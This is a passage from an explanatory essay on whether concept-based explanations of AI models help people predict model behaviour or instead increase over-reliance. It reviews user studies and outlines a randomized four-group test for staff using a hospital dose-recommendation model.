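Each participant saw one kind of explanation and then rated each property as relevant or irrelevant to the network. One group saw the simplest kind, a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, ordered from those the network was very sure were Peekies to those it was very sure were Stretchies. A second group saw automatically discovered concepts, each with example pictures and highlighted regions. A third saw counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changed until the network classified it differently. People did better with the grid than with the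 concepts. They did about as well with counterfactuals as with the grid overall, and better for some properties. The grid wasn't unusually good, since the 50 participants in an earlier test had struggled to find both biases with it.

A text experiment had the opposite result. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that discovers its own concepts. During training, a language model tries to describe each concept and find it in new texts, and the classifier learns to favour concepts for which this works. The researchers then tested simulatability with 24 people and 20 texts from each of two datasets, beer reviews and news articles. Participants first classified each text themselves, then saw an explanation and predicted the classifier's answer.

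| | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Sun and colleagues' concepts | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| Three older concept methods | 83.3% to 96.7% | 78.3% to 83.3% |

For beer reviews, readers matched the classifier 98.3% of the time. The classifier was wrong on two to four of the 20 reviews, so a reader who always gave the true answer would have matched it on at most 90%. Readers must therefore have predicted some of its mistakes, which a useful explanation should let them do.

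But the explanation also showed how much each concept contributed to each possible answer, and in this classifier the contributions add up to the output. A reader could find the classifier's answer by comparing the totals, without understanding any of the concepts. Participants had also seen each text once before. Their scores show that people can work out a classifier's answer from an explanation of that answer, but not that they could predict its answer to a new text without an explanation.

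Differences in task, concept quality and comparison could explain why the studies disagree.

| | Task | Concepts | Comparison | Concepts helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furby and colleagues, blackjack | Choose a move | Human-named and mostly accurate | The model's answer alone | Yes |
| Sixt and colleagues | Find what the network uses in general | Discovered and weakly related to the output | 50 pictures sorted by output | No, they did worse |
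| Sun and colleagues | Predict one answer at a time | Discovered, and fully determine the output | The text alone | Yes |

Finding a general bias in a model is harder than predicting one of its answers with the explanation in view. Participants in the study by Sixt and colleagues had to compare many pictures and work out which of several overlapping properties mattered. A highlighted region doesn't show whether the network responds to its colour or its shape. It also may not show that the position of the legs matters, because that position is a relation between parts of the body.

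Their concepts were also weak. The researchers extracted ten and kept the five most closely related to the network's output, but the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34, so even the best concept accounted for about 12% of the variation in the output (0.34² ≈ 0.12). The concepts in Sun and colleagues, by contrast, determined the output completely. The failure is a good reason to distrust weak concepts, which an auditor may well get from the same kind of method, but it is less reason to distrust strong ones.

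The choice of comparison may matter most. A reader who has 50 sorted pictures can look for patterns herself, whereas one who has only a text has no information about the classifier. The advantage of concepts might have shrunk if Sun and colleagues had shown another group examples of the classifier's answers, and concepts might have done better than no information if Sixt and colleagues had made that comparison. The auditor should therefore compare her label both with nothing and with a few of the model's actual answers, which are easy to provide.

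### Why an explanation can increase over-reliance

People who can predict what a model will do may still not know when to follow it. In pilot tests, Sixt and colleagues found that people would approve a model for use even when they knew it was biased. Automation bias is one reason why knowing about a fault may not change what people do. A nurse may know that a model sometimes gets children's doses wrong and still give its answer more weight than the chart in front of her.

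Ibrahim and colleagues attribute over-reliance partly to limits on time and attention. When checking an answer takes more effort than people can spare, they may accept it by default, usually without deciding to hand over responsibility. People who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking are more likely to do this. Features such as citations, orderly structure and a confident tone add to the problem, because people easily mistake polish for reliability.

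An explanation can have the same effect. Suppose the medication model lists "concerns a child", "liquid medicine" and "dose depends on weight" beside its answer. The nurse may take the list as evidence that the model worked out the dose carefully. It is evidence only if such lists appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose 70% of the answers are right. If a sensible list accompanies 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, seeing it should leave her estimate at 70%. If it accompanies only 45% of wrong answers, the estimate should rise to

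$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.45} \approx 0.82$$

The reader can't tell from the list which of these is true, but the auditor can find out by comparing the model's explanations for right answers with those for wrong ones.

### Fluent explanations with something missing

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how well people notice faults in a fluent explanation. They used 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a text. In the explanations, an AI model reasoned step by step to a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They left some explanations intact and put one kind of error into each of the others. Each of 800 participants read a single explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

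| Explanation | Said there was an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People missed most of the omissions, and they agreed with the verdict almost as much as when nothing was missing. Confident wording made them less likely to report an error (40.5% reported one, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording) but hardly changed their agreement or trust. Participants who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 on average, close to the 3.23 for intact explanations, while those who noticed one rated it at 1.99. People who already disliked a verdict may have looked harder for faults, so this doesn't prove that noticing errors lowers trust.

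The usual fault of a concept label is also omission. "Cautious about medication" contains no contradictions or invented details, but it leaves out the children's doses. The manager is less able to notice this than the participants were, because they could see the situation and he doesn't have the 10,000 answers, so he will probably miss it too.

However, the 39.4% figure doesn't carry over to concept labels. Moral verdicts have no agreed right answer, and participants may have thought some of the missing steps too obvious to state. A label is also much shorter than a chain of reasoning, so readers may expect it to leave things out. Participants only rated their trust and never had to act on a verdict, so the study doesn't measure over-reliance in the sense used in the table for readers A and B.

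Another AI model can help the auditor catch omissions, but not reliably. Park and colleagues gave six models the same task, and omissions were again the hardest to detect, with the models catching 30% to 68% of them. Prompting them specifically about missing premises raised detection to 90%, but also made them wrongly flag half of the intact explanations.

### What the remedies do and what they cost

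A review of 22 experiments gives little reason to expect that misplaced trust is easy to fix. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed studies that measured whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. They classified the effect of the remedies as positive in seven studies, negative in five, and absent or unclear in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so the review provides little evidence about pharmacists.

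Letting people change concept values has helped when they knew the correct values. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier document recommender whose suggestions became 20% to 47% more accurate when users could edit the concepts that described their interests. People know their own interests, but they may not know what value to give a model for "plaque". In another study Furby and colleagues describe, people who could choose which part of an image a model should focus on labelled 72.7% of images correctly, compared with 73.6% for people shown fixed predictions.

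In the blackjack experiment, using the sliders was associated with higher accuracy only when the model was often wrong. This is as expected, since a correction can help only when the model has made a mistake. The sliders also take time and effort, and more than half of the players who had them never used them. Before offering such a tool, the hospital should check that correcting a concept improves the answer.

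Another remedy is to make people think before they see the model's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such designs, including one that required people to give their own answer first. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. A hospital that adopted such a design could therefore find that its staff dislike it and that it helps least where over-reliance is most likely.

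People who have committed to an answer may also be slower to accept good advice. A remedy that turned reader A into reader B would halve over-reliance without increasing the number of correct decisions. It would still look like a success in a study that reports only over-reliance.

The third remedy makes errors easier to find. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. In their experiments, people solved mazes with an AI's suggestions, and explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking a suggestion much easier than solving the maze unaided.

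Arithmetic of the same kind applies to the nurse. If c is the time it takes to check one answer and e is the share of answers that are wrong, and if checking always reveals an error, then

$$\text{time spent per error found} = \frac{c}{e}$$

Suppose she believes that one dose in 100 is wrong. If each check takes four minutes, she would expect to spend 400 minutes to find one error, and on a busy ward she probably won't. If the answer shows the child's weight, the dose per kilogram and the page of the hospital's formulary (its list of approved medicines and doses), she can check it in 15 seconds, or 25 minutes per error. An explanation that only makes the model look competent doesn't shorten the four-minute check, but it lowers her estimate of the error rate, so checking seems even less worthwhile.

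The concept "cautious about medication" gives the nurse nothing to check. A concept such as "bone spur" is better, because a radiologist can look for the spur on the x-ray. Designing explanations that people can check takes work, and some answers can't be checked quickly. The nurse may also check only what the explanation mentions. If it shows the correct weight and dose per kilogram but leaves out the child's kidney disease, she could confirm every line and still give the wrong dose.

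### A test for the hospital

The auditor can test whether her explanation makes staff rely too much on the medication model by randomly assigning them to four groups. All four groups answer the same written questions about doses, and no patients are involved.

| Group | What its members see | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No model | The question only | Shows which mistakes people make unaided |
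| No explanation | The question and the model's answer | Shows the effect of the answer itself |
| Concepts | The same, after reading the auditor's label | Tests the explanation |
| Raw examples | The same, after reading ten of the model's earlier answers | Shows whether concepts do better than plain cases |

The concept label and the ten examples should take about the same time to read. If the label mentions exceptions, the examples should include some too, or the comparison will favor the label.

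Before the main questions, everyone except the group without the model predicts whether the model will attach a warning to each of 20 new questions, and rates their confidence in each prediction from 0 to 100. They don't see the answers or any explanation of them. Half of these questions should be about children's doses. If people who read the label are 85% confident on average but right only 60% of the time, they are overconfident by 25 points.

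The main part has 40 questions, each with two possible doses. The auditor picks a set of model answers that is 70% correct and includes both errors and exceptions to the label.

| | Answer has a warning, as the label suggests | Answer has no warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Dose is right** | 20 | 8 |
| **Dose is wrong** | 6 | 6 |

She needs all four kinds because a missing warning and a wrong dose are different faults. If staff follow two of the six wrong doses that carry a warning but five of the six that don't, they may be relying on the warning to spot danger and assuming that a dose without one is safe. A single figure for all 12 wrong doses would hide this difference.

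For each group that sees the model's answers, she calculates over-reliance on the 12 wrong doses and under-reliance on the 28 right ones. She also records how confident people are in each decision and how long they take to make it. They should be less confident when they accept a wrong dose than when they accept a right one. If they are equally confident, the explanation isn't helping them tell the two apart.

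She shouldn't ask people for their own answer before they see the model's. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used a procedure with more than one step, such as answering, seeing the advice and answering again. This makes it easy to measure how often people switch to the model's answer, but asking first can also reduce over-reliance, so the study may underestimate over-reliance on a ward where nobody asks. She can instead estimate the model's influence by comparing the concept group with the group that has no model. If 50% of decisions in the concept group match the model's wrong doses, and 20% do in the group that never saw them, the model and its explanation together account for about 30 percentage points. Comparing the concept group with the no-explanation group then shows how much of that difference comes from the explanation.

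She would need about 45 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 35%, so twelve people would not be enough. This estimate assumes a correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions on different wrong doses. She should choose the main comparison in advance and use a two-tailed test, because an explanation can increase over-reliance as well as reduce it.

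The test contains far more errors than the hospital would normally see, so the manager has to convert the results. Suppose the model gives a wrong dose in 2% of its answers in normal use, and the concept group shows over-reliance of 50% and under-reliance of 14%. Out of 1,000 answers, staff would follow 10 of the 20 wrong doses and reject about 137 of the 980 right ones. The manager can then weigh these two kinds of mistake against each other. Staff may follow more than ten wrong doses, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Once the model is in use, the hospital should therefore keep counting how often staff look up a dose before they give it.
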